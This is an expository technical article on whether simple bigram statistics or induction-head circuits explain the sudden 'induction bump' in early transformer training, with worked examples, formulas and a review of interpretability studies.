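# Do simple token statistics explain sudden gains early in transformer training?

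## Token statistics, circuits and a small worked example

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the text so far. Tokens are whole words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, describe the transformer as the standard architecture for large language models. Developers train a transformer on a very large body of text, called the corpus, by repeatedly adjusting its weights (the numbers that determine its computation) so that it assigns more probability to the token that comes next in the text.

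Early in training, a transformer's predictions sometimes improve abruptly, and they occasionally improve when researchers remove part of a trained model. One explanation is that the model has learned, or reverted to, a simple statistic of language, such as the fact that "Obama" often follows "Barack". Another is that it has formed a circuit, a set of components that together carry out an identifiable computation. The best-known candidate is the induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts whatever followed it. Induction heads form during the induction bump, a short stretch of training in which the model's error curve bends. The two explanations are easy to confuse because both concern which token follows which.

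Researchers track training through checkpoints, which are saved copies of the model, and usually measure the loss and top-1 accuracy of each one. Loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the true next token. With natural logarithms, loss is measured in nats, so a probability of one half for the true token gives a loss of ln 2, or 0.693 nats. Top-1 accuracy is the share of positions at which the model's most probable token is the true one. Loss can fall without any change in accuracy. For example, if the probability of the true token rises from 0.1 to 0.4 while a wrong token stays at 0.5, the loss at that position falls by 1.386 nats, but the wrong token is still the most probable.

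### Pairs in the corpus and pairs in the text

The simplest statistic is the unigram: how often each token occurs, whatever stands before it. The corpus bigram is how often one token directly follows another in the whole training corpus, and longer n-grams do the same for a token after a given sequence of n−1 tokens. All of these are ratios of counts. Nguyen (2024), in *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, writes the prediction of token $t$ after a context $\alpha$ as

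$$R_\alpha(t) = \frac{\#\{\alpha t\}}{\#\{\alpha *\}}$$

that is, the number of times the corpus contains $\alpha$ followed by $t$, divided by the number of times it contains $\alpha$ followed by anything. An empty $\alpha$ gives the unigram, and an $\alpha$ of one token gives the corpus bigram.

The in-context bigram takes its counts from the current text and predicts the token that followed the present one earlier in that text. In a short story about a man named Barack Miller, the corpus bigram favours "Obama" after every "Barack", while the in-context bigram favours "Miller" from the second mention on. In a news report about the former president, both favour "Obama", so a correct prediction there doesn't distinguish between them. In *Birth of a Transformer*, Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023) built an artificial language around this contrast, with "global" pairs that hold in every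 sequence and other pairs that change from one sequence to the next.

### Four tokens

A language with four tokens, A, B, C and D, is small enough to work out by hand. The token after A is B with probability 1/2, and C or D with probability 1/4 each. The token after B, C or D is always A. The text therefore alternates between A and one of the other tokens, so A fills half of all positions, B a quarter, and C and D an eighth each.

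A uniform model gives each token probability 1/4, so its loss is ln 4 at every position. A model that predicts from unigram frequencies has an average loss of ½ ln 2 + ¼ ln 4 + ¼ ln 8, and its best single guess is always A. A model that predicts from the corpus bigrams has zero loss after B, C or D, where the next token is certain. After A, its average loss is ½ ln 2 + ½ ln 4, or 1.040 nats, and its best guess, B, is right half the time. Its average loss over all positions is 0.520 nats.

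| Predictor | Loss (nats) | Top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform guess | 1.386 | 25% |
| Unigrams | 1.213 | 50% |
| Corpus bigrams | 0.520 | 75% |

No model can do better on this language, because each successor of A is a fresh draw.

Now suppose the successor of A is drawn only once per document, with the same probabilities. Half of the documents read A B A B A B..., a quarter read A C A C..., and a quarter read A D A D.... If the documents are equally long, the bigram counts over the corpus stay the same, so B still follows half of all A's. A model that knows only the corpus bigrams still has a loss of 0.520 and an accuracy of 75%, but it is now always right in the B documents and right half the time in the others.

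A model that also uses the current document can do much better than any table of corpus pairs, even an exact one. Suppose the text opens with A C. The corpus table already predicts A after C, and the model can use the text itself to predict C after every later A, so it can reach 100% accuracy and zero loss after the first pair. The only unavoidable loss is on the first successor, which adds 1.040 nats once per document, or about 0.010 nats per token over a hundred predictions.

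Copying from the text does not always beat using the corpus table. In the first version of the language, repeating whatever last followed A is right with probability 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/16, or 37.5%, while always guessing B, as the corpus table does, is right 50% of the time. In-context bigrams help only to the extent that texts have regularities of their own.

### What the layers can compute

A transformer first uses a matrix $W_E$ to replace each token with a vector, its embedding. Attention layers then move information between positions. Each attention layer has several heads working in parallel. At every position, a head assigns weights to the current and earlier positions, then adds up transformed copies of the vectors there according to those weights. Feed-forward layers transform the vector at each position separately. Every layer adds its output to a running sum, and a final matrix, the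 unembedding $W_U$, turns that sum into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts these scores into probabilities.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) analyzes what transformers with attention layers but no feed-forward layers can do at each depth. With no layers, the scores are $W_U W_E$ applied to the current token, so no other position can affect the output. At best, training can make this product approximate the logarithms of the corpus bigram probabilities.

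In the four-token language, an embedding of one number per token is enough. A is embedded as 1, and B, C and D as −1. The unembedding multiplies that number by −10 to score A, by ln 2 to score B, and by 0 to score C and D. When the present token is A, the scores are −10, 0.693, 0 and 0, which softmax turns into almost exactly 0, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. When the present token is B, C or D, the signs flip and A receives nearly all the probability. The loss is within a ten-thousandth of a nat of the lowest loss achievable using the corpus's bigram statistics. Natural text is harder to fit. A vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens has 2.5 billion possible pairs, but the embeddings in the small models that Elhage and colleagues studied typically have 768 dimensions, so the product of the embedding and unembedding stores a compressed approximation of the bigram table.

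Every transformer has a direct path, the route from the embedding straight to the output scores. In a deeper model, this path need not hold the whole bigram table. Elhage and colleagues describe it there as a kind of remainder, which often covers pairs that no broader grammatical rule predicts, such as "Barack" followed by "Obama". Feed-forward layers can store pairs too, since they work on one position at a time and have access to the current token. A search for a bigram subnetwork, the part of a trained model that carries its bigram predictions, therefore has to extend beyond the direct path.

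An embedding-based prior can mean two things. One is the direct path's prediction, which can be computed from token vectors alone. The other is similarity to the context. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, measure this as the cosine similarity (1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles) between a word's embedding and the average embedding of the words in its context. They take the embeddings from fastText, a separate tool for making word vectors, rather than from the language model under study. They also cite an experiment in which putting the word "airplane" in front of "I want to become a ..." made "pilot" a more probable completion for BERT, an older transformer that fills in blanks. Unlike the direct path, which uses only the current token, similarity depends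 on the whole context, though it ignores word order. Michaelov and colleagues report that similarity correlates with models' predictions, but they know of no direct evidence that it plays a causal role.

One attention layer gives the model access to earlier tokens. Elhage and colleagues multiply out the matrices and get a sum with one term for each path from an input token to the output. If $t_i$ stands for the token at position $i$, and $A^h_{ij}$ for the weight that head $h$ at position $i$ gives to position $j$, then

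$$\text{scores}_i = W_U W_E\, t_i + \sum_h \sum_{j \le i} A^h_{ij}\; W_U W^h_{OV} W_E\, t_j$$

The first term is the direct path. In the second, each head has a fixed table, $W_U W^h_{OV} W_E$, of how much any source token raises or lowers the score of any next token, and the attention weights determine which source tokens count. Elhage and colleagues read this as a bigram model plus a set of skip-trigrams, patterns such as "keep ... in mind" that link an earlier token, the present token and the next one, with a gap after the first. A head that has learned both "keep ... in mind" and "keep ... at bay" must also raise "keep ... in bay", because separate tables determine which source token the head attends to and what effect that token has. The researchers found many such errors. Most of the heads, though, were simpler copying heads, which raise the probability of the tokens they attend to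 at places where those tokens could plausibly come next. In one model, 10 of the 12 heads did this.

A one-layer model is not literally a set of skip-trigrams. A head's attention weights sum to one, so more attention to one token means less to the others, and an earlier token can change what the rest of the text contributes. A sum of skip-trigrams cannot, for example, predict the letter after Q in all four of the strings W Y Q T, W Z Q F, X Y Q F and X Z Q T. In such a sum, the letters W, X, Y and Z each add a fixed amount (w, x, y and z) to T's score minus F's. The first and last strings require w + y and x + z to be positive, so the total of all four amounts must be positive. The middle two require w + z and x + y to be negative, so the same total must also be negative, which is impossible.

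Two heads in a single layer can solve this task. If X is present, the first head attends almost entirely to X and writes nothing. If X is absent, it attends to Y and writes T, or to Z and writes F. The second head does the same with W in place of X and the two outputs swapped. Elhage and colleagues mention briefly that the attention weights depend on all the source tokens at once, but their summary of the one-layer model omits the consequence. Their account of the model with no layers still holds. In practice, separating statistics from circuits requires knowing which tokens tend to occur together in a one-layer model's data, because the tables inside the model are not enough to work out what it predicts.

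Even so, one layer has trouble with induction. The head must attend to a position based on the token just before it, but in the first layer the vector at each position contains no information about the previous token. With two layers, the first can add the previous token's identity to that vector before the second attends to it. Suppose "Barack Miller" appeared earlier in the text and "Barack" has just appeared again.

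1. In the first layer, a previous-token head copies information about each token to the position after it. The position of "Miller" now carries a trace of "Barack".
2. In the second layer, the induction head at the new "Barack" looks for positions that carry a trace of the same token. It finds "Miller".
3. The head copies the token at that position, so the score of "Miller" rises.

Elhage and colleagues tested this account on sequences of random tokens repeated three times. The heads still attended to the right places, even though corpus statistics are useless on such sequences. *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* (2024) describes a variant in which two attention layers with one head each are enough to count how often each token has followed the current one in the text, which yields in-context frequencies instead of a single copied token.

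*One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) proves that a one-layer transformer can solve the task only if its size grows at least in proportion to the text length n. The task is to output, at every position, the token that followed the most recent earlier occurrence of the current token. Size here means the number of heads times the embedding dimension times the bits of numerical precision. A two-layer transformer can solve the task with a fixed number of heads and a fixed embedding dimension, using precision that grows as the logarithm of n.

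The proof treats the model as a way of sending messages. Alice holds k bits, Bob holds a number between 1 and k, and Bob must learn the bit at that place from a single message from Alice. In general, she has to send all k bits. Their text alternates her bits with filler symbols and ends with a question mark. Bob also puts a question mark in place of the filler just before the bit he wants. A transformer that performs induction will then output that bit. But each head in a single layer only computes a weighted average over positions, and Alice can summarize her share of it as one partial average and one total weight. Sending these for all heads takes a number of bits proportional to the model's size, so the size must be at least proportional to k. This bound describes how size must grow with k if the model is to be right on every input. A large one-layer model may manage short texts, and a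 smaller one may be right much of the time, so it is safer to say that induction normally needs two layers.

The four-token language with fixed successors does not need induction, because each document contains only one of B, C and D. A single copying head can attend from A to whichever of them has appeared and raise its score, which gives the same 100% after the first pair. Induction becomes necessary if we add a fifth token, E, whose successor each document also draws from B, C and D. If B follows A and C follows E, a copying head at A finds both B and C in the text but has no information about which one came after A. The artificial language of Bietti and colleagues has this form. They took single-character and pair frequencies from Shakespeare, picked several trigger characters, and gave each trigger a new fixed successor in every sequence. When predicting those successors after a trigger's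 first occurrence, a two-layer transformer reached over 99% accuracy if the triggers were the same in all sequences and 95% if they varied. A one-layer transformer reached around 55%.

### Predicting the outputs and accounting for the change

Whether token statistics explain a sudden gain depends on whether they predict the model's outputs and whether they account for the change in those outputs. Nguyen makes a related distinction between describing a model, which means finding a rule that matches each prediction after the fact, and explaining it, which means stating in advance which rule will apply and why. His results are descriptions. The model's top token agreed with that of the best-fitting rule from a family of n-gram rules for 79% of predictions on a corpus of simple children's stories and 68% on Wikipedia. These figures measure agreement with the model, not accuracy on the text, and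 the choice of rule uses the model's own output. They show that a matching statistic usually exists, but not how the model arrives at its prediction.

In the four-token language, corpus bigrams can pass the first test and fail the second. Suppose that a model trained on documents with fixed successors learns the corpus bigrams, stays at a loss of 0.520 for a while, and then suddenly begins to use each document's own successor. After the jump, its top choice still agrees with the corpus table at 75% of positions, because B follows A in half of the documents and A always follows the other tokens. Measured by agreement alone, corpus bigrams describe the new model fairly well, but they explain none of its rise in accuracy from 75% to 100%, which comes entirely from positions after A in the C and D documents.

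Token statistics could, however, explain an earlier drop in the same model's loss. Going from unigrams to corpus bigrams lowers the loss from 1.213 to 0.520. The difference, ln 2, is the information that the current token carries about the next one. If one checkpoint's predictions match the unigrams, a later checkpoint's match the corpus bigrams, and the loss falls by ln 2 between them, then bigram statistics account for the change in outputs. This would not show whether the model stores the bigram table in the direct path or in a feed-forward layer.

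A model's outputs don't always show which circuit it uses. On four tokens with fixed successors, a model with a copying head and a model with an induction head make identical predictions after the first pair, so their losses are identical too. Distinguishing them requires changing the model or its data. One way is ablation, which removes or overwrites a component and measures what changes. Without the previous-token head, the induction head can no longer find the successor of A, while the copying head works as before. Another way is to add E to the training text, because only the model with the induction head could then keep the two successors apart.

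## The induction bump and the bigram objection

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022), a study from Anthropic, tied the induction bump to a circuit. The researchers followed 34 transformers through training and ran more than 50,000 ablations of single attention heads. Most of the models were small, with one to six layers, and some of these had no feed-forward layers. The small models trained on about 10 billion tokens each, and the researchers saved a checkpoint every 50 steps, or 200 per model. Six larger models, with 13 million to 13 billion parameters (trainable weights), had only 14 or 15 checkpoints each.

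To measure how much a model gains from context, they compared its loss at two places in a text:

$$\text{in-context score} = L_{50} - L_{500}$$

Here $L_{50}$ is the average loss on the 50th token of a text and $L_{500}$ the average loss on the 500th. Fifty tokens are usually enough to establish the language and the type of document, so the score mostly reflects how much the next 450 tokens improve the model's predictions. In models with more than one layer, the score rose abruptly from under 0.15 to about 0.4 nats between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, then stayed there. At a score of 0.4, the model typically gives the true token about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th token as at the 50th, since $e^{0.4}$ is about 1.49.

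Those token counts are specific to Anthropic's training set-up. Even within the study, Olsson and colleagues put the change at about 1 to 3 billion tokens when they describe the small models' training. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) reports that the timing depends on the length of the training texts and the number of texts in each training step, but not on model size.

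Induction heads formed in the same window. The loss curve had been flattening but briefly became steeper again, forming the bump. One-layer models had no bump, formed no induction heads and never developed much of an in-context score.

### The tokens that improved

An average loss doesn't show which predictions have changed, so Olsson and colleagues also tracked individual tokens. They picked one token from each of 10,000 texts and recorded the loss on those tokens at every checkpoint. Subtracting each token's loss at the start of the bump from its loss at the end gives the change for that token. When they reduced each checkpoint's 10,000 losses to the two dimensions along which the models varied most, every model with more than one layer moved in one direction until the bump and then turned sharply.

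Olsson and colleagues also went through the opening of the first Harry Potter book token by token. Most of the changes were at words the passage repeats. "The Dursleys", which takes four tokens, appears several times, and the model became much better at predicting the last of the four. It became worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter" because both earlier uses of "Mrs" had come before "Dursley", so after the bump it wrongly expected "Dursley" again. They offer the passage as an anecdote, and their systematic evidence comes from the 10,000 tokens.

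A made-up example shows why the two changes belong together. Suppose "Mrs Dursley" appeared earlier in the text, and before the bump a model gives "Dursley" and "Potter" a probability of 0.02 each after "Mrs". After the bump, it halves all its previous probabilities and adds the other half to the word that followed "Mrs" earlier. "Dursley" now has 0.51 and "Potter" 0.01. The loss falls by 3.24 nats when the next word is "Dursley" and rises by 0.69 nats when it is anything else. Copying therefore lowers the average loss if the earlier pair recurs more than about 18% of the time, so training will favor it even if it causes quite a few mistakes like the one at "Mrs Potter".

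### The objection

Anthropic's researchers discussed the bump in an informal video talk before they published the paper. The Transformer Circuits Thread, their site for this research, lists the talks under December 2021 and the paper under March 2022. A viewer who replied to the talk on the bump was surprised by the sample of improved tokens. The viewer had expected gains that required the model to learn from the text in its context, but these seemed to correspond to bigram rules or something close to them. A one-layer network could start learning such bigrams at the first training step, so it was unclear why a deeper network would take so long to begin.

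The viewer suggested an explanation but called it speculation. In a network with several layers, many first-layer units might start learning the same function at once, and the loss would fall quickly. The second layer would then cut its connections to all but the units that learned it first, while the loss fell slowly. The disconnected units could then learn something else, and the loss would fall quickly again. The bump would be part of this sequence. One graph in the talk seemed to fit this explanation, because some heads rose to the maximum induction score while others started to rise and then fell.

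The viewer was right that the improved tokens follow bigram rules, but the objection only works if those are corpus bigrams. The changes in the Harry Potter passage suggest that they are in-context bigrams. A prediction based on corpus bigrams depends only on the current token. If the model had only learned that "Dursley" often comes after "Mrs", its prediction would have improved as much at the first "Mrs Dursley" as at the second. The model improved mainly on sequences that had already appeared in the passage. The training data included books from the internet and could have contained Harry Potter, but a pair memorized from the corpus would still improve the prediction at its first appearance in the passage.

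The in-context score is also evidence against the bigram explanation. The 50th and 500th tokens of a text come from much the same mix of words, so learning a corpus bigram lowers the loss at both positions by about the same amount and barely changes the difference between them. Olsson and colleagues note that the direct path can't contribute to in-context learning. A late burst of corpus-bigram learning could bend the loss curve, but it would not explain why the score more than doubled.

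Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, later tested where the rise in the score comes from. They trained two models with a billion parameters each on the same text. For one, they left out the loss on every token that the model could have predicted by copying from an earlier occurrence of the same pair, which was 31.7% of all tokens. The sudden rise in the score disappeared in that model. It also disappeared in the ordinary model when they computed the score only at positions where such copying gives a wrong prediction or none.

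Dropping nearly a third of the training signal might itself harm the model, so they also trained a model with the same number of tokens dropped at random. After 5,000 steps, this model could complete a repeated random sequence 93.5% of the time, compared with 93.7% for the ordinary model and 13.3% for the model trained without the copyable tokens. The rise in the score therefore depends on repetition within the text. This doesn't rule out that the model also learned corpus bigrams at the same time, because the score barely measures them.

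### One-layer models and smeared keys

The missing bump in one-layer models rules out some simple explanations. Olsson and colleagues trained the small models on the same tokens in the same order and changed the training settings at the same points. The learning rate, which sets how large each adjustment to the weights is, increased over the first 1.5 billion tokens, so it was still rising when the bump began in the other small models. But the one-layer model had the same increase without a bump. For the same reason, the bump can't come from an unusual stretch of training text, or from corpus bigrams that every transformer learns at that point.

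The bump could still come from corpus bigrams that only deeper models learn late. A one-layer model might learn nearly all of its bigrams early because little else competes for the direct path. In a deeper model, the layers might at first duplicate each other's work and leave some bigrams for later. The viewer's guess has this form. It requires a second layer to do the pruning, so it predicts no bump in a one-layer model, as the induction account does. The one-layer control alone therefore cannot decide between them. Olsson and colleagues themselves call it weak evidence, because one-layer models might differ from deeper ones in many ways.

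They therefore changed the architecture so that a single layer could perform induction. In an attention head, each position supplies a vector called a key, and the head gives more weight to positions whose keys match what the current position is searching for. In the first layer, a key normally carries information about its own token only. The "smeared key" model mixes in the key of the token before it:

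$$k^h_j \;\leftarrow\; \sigma(\alpha^h)\,k^h_j + \bigl(1-\sigma(\alpha^h)\bigr)\,k^h_{j-1}$$

Here $k^h_j$ is the key of head $h$ at position $j$. Each head has one trainable number $\alpha^h$, which $\sigma$ maps to a fraction between 0 and 1. The head is ordinary if this fraction is 1. If it is close to 0, the key at "Miller" in "Barack Miller" is nearly the key of "Barack". A head at a later "Barack" can then find that position by its key and copy "Miller", without needing a previous-token head in an earlier layer.

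A one-layer model with smeared keys went through the bump and developed a substantial in-context score, while an ordinary one-layer model with the same training did not. In two-layer models, the change came earlier with smeared keys.

This result is hard to reconcile with the viewer's guess, because a one-layer model has no second layer to cut connections to redundant units in the first. It also counts against the explanation that the model learns corpus bigrams late, because both one-layer models have the same direct path and smearing the keys doesn't make the current token a better predictor of the next one. However, a head that can respond to pairs of neighbouring tokens might also help the model with longer phrases from the corpus, so this result alone does not establish that only induction improved.

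*Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) describes a related change that had the opposite effect on induction heads, which was to add a dedicated copying head to an otherwise ordinary transformer. On repeated random sequences 128 tokens long, the ordinary part of these models had 4 induction heads, while models without the copying head had 13 to 15. The models with the copying head also copied better overall. Training seems to produce fewer induction heads when another component already does the copying.

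### Repeated random tokens

Olsson and colleagues identified induction heads using repeated random tokens, as Elhage and colleagues had done. They drew 25 tokens at random, excluding the most and least common, and repeated the sequence four times. A head's prefix-matching score is the average share of its attention that goes to tokens right after earlier copies of the current token. For example, if the sequence contains "lamp seven" and the current token is a later "lamp", the score measures how much attention goes to "seven". An induction head must also raise the probability of the token it attends to.

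The test excludes heads that read from a stored table of corpus pairs, as well as the simpler copying heads found in one-layer models. Heads that pass it appeared abruptly during the bump in every model with more than one layer. This is hard to reconcile with the viewer's reading, because learning a set of corpus bigrams late would not make a model good at continuing random sequences.

The test can't measure how much these heads contribute on ordinary text. In a comment published with the paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, reported an experiment that did. His team took two-layer models without feed-forward layers and replaced the heads' attention with idealized patterns. They then measured how much of the increase in loss from removing each head was avoided by using the idealized pattern instead. For the previous-token head, a pattern that attended exactly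 to the previous token avoided 99% of the increase. For the induction head, a pattern that attended only to exact matches and to the first token of the text avoided about 65%. Allowing it to match two preceding tokens instead of one added another 10%. This suggests that literal copying accounts for most of an induction head's effect on the loss, but that about a quarter comes from something less literal. Scherlis also reports that the heads match some tokens with similar meanings.

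### Undoing the bump by ablation

Olsson and colleagues used ablation to connect the heads to the tokens whose loss changed. For each small model, they took the list of 10,000 loss changes between the start and end of the bump, scaled it to length one, and called it the "before-and-after" vector. They then removed one head from a checkpoint, recorded how the loss on each of the same tokens changed, and took the dot product of the two lists (multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the products). A negative dot product means that removing the head pushes the losses back towards where they were before the bump.

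Suppose, for example, that there are three tokens, and over the bump the loss falls by 3 nats on a repeated name, rises by 1 nat on a new name, and stays the same on a common phrase. The list (−3, 1, 0) has length $\sqrt{10}$, or 3.16, and scaling it to length 1 gives (−0.95, 0.32, 0). If removing a head changes the losses by (2, −0.5, 0), the dot product with the scaled list is −2.06, so removing that head reverses about 65% of the change. If removing another head changes the losses by (0, 0, 2), the dot product is zero, because that head affects only the common phrase, whose loss didn't change during the bump.

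In the small models, the dot product was negative for induction heads. If the bump had consisted mainly of corpus bigrams stored in the direct path or in feed-forward layers, removing induction heads would have left most of the improvement. The result also counts against the possibility that induction heads form at the same time as the gain without contributing to it. In small models without feed-forward layers, almost all of the in-context score came from induction heads, from the start of the bump to the end of training. Removing most other heads raised the score because some tokens can be predicted in more than one way.

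The ablation method underestimates the importance of previous-token heads. Olsson and colleagues ran each model twice, first to record where every head attended and then with one head's output removed and those attention patterns held fixed. A previous-token head helps mainly by guiding the induction head's attention, so this kind of ablation leaves much of its contribution intact. There were also exceptions among the models. In a six-layer model without feed-forward layers, removing a head that appeared late in training also looked like reversing the bump, even though it wasn't an induction head, and they had no explanation for this.

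None of these experiments compared the models' outputs with corpus bigram counts, so a small late gain in corpus bigrams could have accompanied the bump. But the main change involved pairs from the text, and in the small models, induction heads account for much of it.

### The delay and the race

The viewer's question about the delay rests partly on a wrong premise. An ordinary one-layer model can learn corpus bigrams from the first step, but it lacks the circuit that deeper models use for in-context bigrams like the "Dursley" example. Olsson and colleagues suggest that models first reduce their loss in easier ways, such as memorizing bigrams, and learn induction later because it is harder and reduces loss less. An induction head is also of little use until a previous-token head exists, and later work found that the bump has two parts, with previous-token heads starting to form in the first.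 Why the gain is so sharp is a separate question, since learning even a single association can follow an S-shaped curve.

The evidence supports the idea of a race better than the idea of late bigrams. In the ordinary model that Şahin and colleagues trained, 12 of the 128 heads reached prefix-matching scores above 80% early in training, and many heads' scores peaked and then declined, as the viewer had noticed in Anthropic's graph. They also found signs that some heads have an advantage from the start. When they fed previous-token information from a partly trained model into the same model with its initial random weights, the highest prefix-matching score rose from 0.076 to 0.122. The heads that responded most were also among the strongest prefix-matching heads at the end of training.

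*Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) studies such competition in a simplified three-layer transformer with one head per layer. The task can only be solved by induction, and the circuit can be built in several ways across the three layers. After training, the researchers kept one candidate circuit at a time and measured the loss. Which circuit gave the lowest loss depended on the initial weights.

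Redundant components may well compete during the bump, but they seem to be competing to perform induction. In the graph the viewer described, the losing heads turned back shortly after the winners peaked. Most of the in-context gain had happened by then, so whatever those heads learned afterward is unlikely to have caused it.

### Larger models

Olsson and colleagues rate their evidence that induction heads provide most in-context learning as strong and causal for small models without feed-forward layers, medium and causal for small models with them, and only medium and correlational for large models. They ran no ablations on the larger models, partly because of the compute required. A bigger model has more heads to remove and each run takes longer, so the total compute grows faster than model size.

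The timing is also less precise for the larger models, whose checkpoints came at step numbers that doubled each time. One checkpoint fell at 2.15 billion tokens, and the next came at about 4.3 billion for the models that kept the same amount of text per step. Only one checkpoint therefore lies between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, so two changes that seem simultaneous could have happened at quite different times.

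Even if induction heads and the gain did appear together, both could have a common cause. Olsson and colleagues suggest that the bump might be when a model learns to combine heads in different layers. This would make induction heads possible, but it could also produce other circuits, and a large model has room for many of them. The smeared-key result shows that a model can get the gain without combining layers, but only in one-layer models, where few alternatives to induction heads exist.

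The in-context score settles at about 0.4 nats in both a two-layer model and a model with 13 billion parameters, even though the larger model predicts better at every position. Most of the larger model's advantage arises within the first ten tokens, which the score doesn't cover. The mechanism behind the score may also change while the score stays constant. As predictions at the 50th token improve over training, the remaining 0.4 nats may become harder to gain and require other circuits. Olsson and colleagues are therefore more confident that induction heads explain the gain at the bump than that they explain most in-context learning at the end of training.

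Later results support that caution. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, found a second kind of induction head that copies whole words or concepts instead of single tokens. When they removed the token-level heads, models paraphrased text they would otherwise have copied word for word. Şahin and colleagues tested tasks such as completing "Egypt" with "Cairo" after two other countries and their capitals, keeping the correct answer out of the prompt so that models couldn't copy it. The model trained without the copyable tokens averaged 22.1% on 34 such tasks, compared with 15.1% for the ordinary model, and both began to improve at similar points in training.

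## Why pair frequencies come first, and when that looks sudden

Olsson and colleagues suggested that transformers memorize bigrams before they learn induction because bigrams are easier. Im, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens*, derived a more exact reason from the equations of training. In a simplified transformer, counts from the training corpus determine how each set of weights first changes. Bigram counts affect the weights from the first training step, while everything that involves attention starts later and is much smaller at first.

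The model has attention layers but no feed-forward layers. Each token has its own coordinate instead of a compressed embedding, so the main weight matrices have one row and one column for every token in the vocabulary. In each layer, an attention matrix helps determine which earlier tokens a position attends to, and a value matrix determines what the layer adds to the running sum. An output matrix then turns the sum into scores. It can store a separate value for every pair of tokens, while the embedding and unembedding of an ordinary transformer can only approximate such a table.

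### Three tables of counts

Im and colleagues build all their formulas from three tables. The bigram mapping has the entries

$$\bar B_{ij} = P(i)\,P(j \mid i) - \frac{P(i)}{M}$$

Here $P(i)$ is the share of the corpus's tokens that are $i$, $P(j \mid i)$ is the corpus bigram probability, and $M$ is the size of the vocabulary. The product $P(i)P(j \mid i)$ is the share of adjacent pairs that are $i$ followed by $j$. Subtracting $P(i)/M$ leaves the entry positive if $j$ follows $i$ more often than a uniform guess would predict. Every entry in a row contains the factor $P(i)$, so the model learns the successors of common tokens sooner than those of rare ones.

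The interchangeability mapping, $\Sigma = \bar B^\top \bar B$, compares two tokens by what tends to come before them. Its entries are large for frequent tokens that follow the same words. In TinyStories, a corpus of simple children's stories, it links "happy" with "sad", "excited" and "scared".

The context mapping covers longer distances:

$$\bar\Phi_{ij} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T}\frac{1}{k}\sum_{m=1}^{k} P(x_{k+1}=i,\; x_m=j) \;-\; \mu_j$$

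$T$ is the context length, $x_m$ is the token at position $m$, and $\mu_j$ is a constant that makes each column sum to zero. An entry is large if $j$ makes up a large part of the text before $i$, regardless of where in that text it appears. For "fish", the tokens with high values include "pond", "lake" and "water".

They also include "fish" itself, because a story that mentions a fish once tends to mention it again. A model that has learned the context mapping can therefore copy crudely, since any earlier "fish" makes another "fish" more probable. This copying relies on a corpus statistic about which words recur, though it looks like learning from the text. It is not an in-context bigram, because it ignores which token followed earlier occurrences of the current token.

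### The order of learning

If all weights start at zero, the model at first gives every token the same probability, and each position attends equally to itself and all earlier positions.

1. In the first step, only the output matrix changes. Its gradient compares the pairs in the corpus with those that a uniform guess would produce, so the matrix becomes exactly $\eta \bar B$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. The gradients of the value and attention matrices contain the output matrix as a factor, which is still zero.
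2. In the second step, the value matrices start to change. Attention is still uniform, so their gradient depends on the average of the earlier tokens, which is where the context mapping comes from.
3. In the third step, the attention matrices start to change. Their gradient contains both the output matrix and a value matrix as factors.

Im and colleagues show by induction over the training steps that this pattern continues. After $s$ steps, the leading terms (the largest parts of the weights, if the approximation is good) are

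$$W_O \approx s\eta\,\bar B$$

$$V^{(l)} \approx \binom{s}{2}\eta^2\,\bar\Phi^\top \bar B^\top$$

$$W^{(l)} \approx \left(3\binom{s}{4} + 2\binom{s}{3}\right)\eta^4\,\bar Q$$

for the output matrix and for the value and attention matrices of layer $l$. The coefficients follow from the order of learning. The output matrix grows by the same amount at every step. A value matrix grows in proportion to the current size of the output matrix, so its coefficient adds up 0, 1, 2 and so on, to $s(s-1)/2$. The coefficient of an attention matrix grows roughly as the fourth power of the number of steps.

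Multiplying the leading terms of the value and output matrices gives $\bar\Phi^\top \Sigma$, so attending to "pond" raises the scores of "fish" and of words that tend to follow the same tokens as "fish". The matrix $\bar Q$ determines where to attend. It links the present token to an earlier token if, on average over the corpus, the earlier token helps predict what follows the present one. How much it helps is also calculated as a product of the interchangeability and context mappings.

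All layers have the same leading terms and have not yet taken on the different roles that induction requires. The theory therefore explains a phase in which the whole network, including its attention, reflects corpus statistics.

### How much the theorem guarantees

The formal theorem requires the number of layers $L$ to be at most $\sqrt{T}/4$ and limits the number of steps:

$$s \le \frac{1}{\eta}\,\min\left(\frac{1}{12L},\; \frac{5}{8\sqrt{T}}\right)$$

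For three layers, a context of 200 tokens and a learning rate of 0.005, the two fractions are 0.028 and 0.044. Dividing the smaller one by the learning rate gives 5.6, so the theorem covers five steps. It also bounds the norm of each approximation's error (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) by $3s^2\eta^2$ for the output matrix, $12s^3\eta^3$ for the value matrices and $13s^5\eta^5T$ for the attention matrices.

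| Weights | Coefficient after 5 steps | Error bound | Bound divided by coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 0.025 | 0.0019 | 0.075 |
| Value | 0.00025 | 0.00019 | 0.75 |
| Attention | 0.00000002 | 0.000025 | about 1,160 |

The size of the leading term is the coefficient times the norm of the matrix of counts. For the bigram mapping, this norm is at most the square root of the most common pair's share of the corpus. If that pair makes up 1% of all pairs, the norm is at most 0.1 and the leading term at most 0.0025, barely above the error bound of 0.0019. If it makes up 0.5%, the error bound is larger than the leading term. For the value matrices, the error bound is already larger at 1%.

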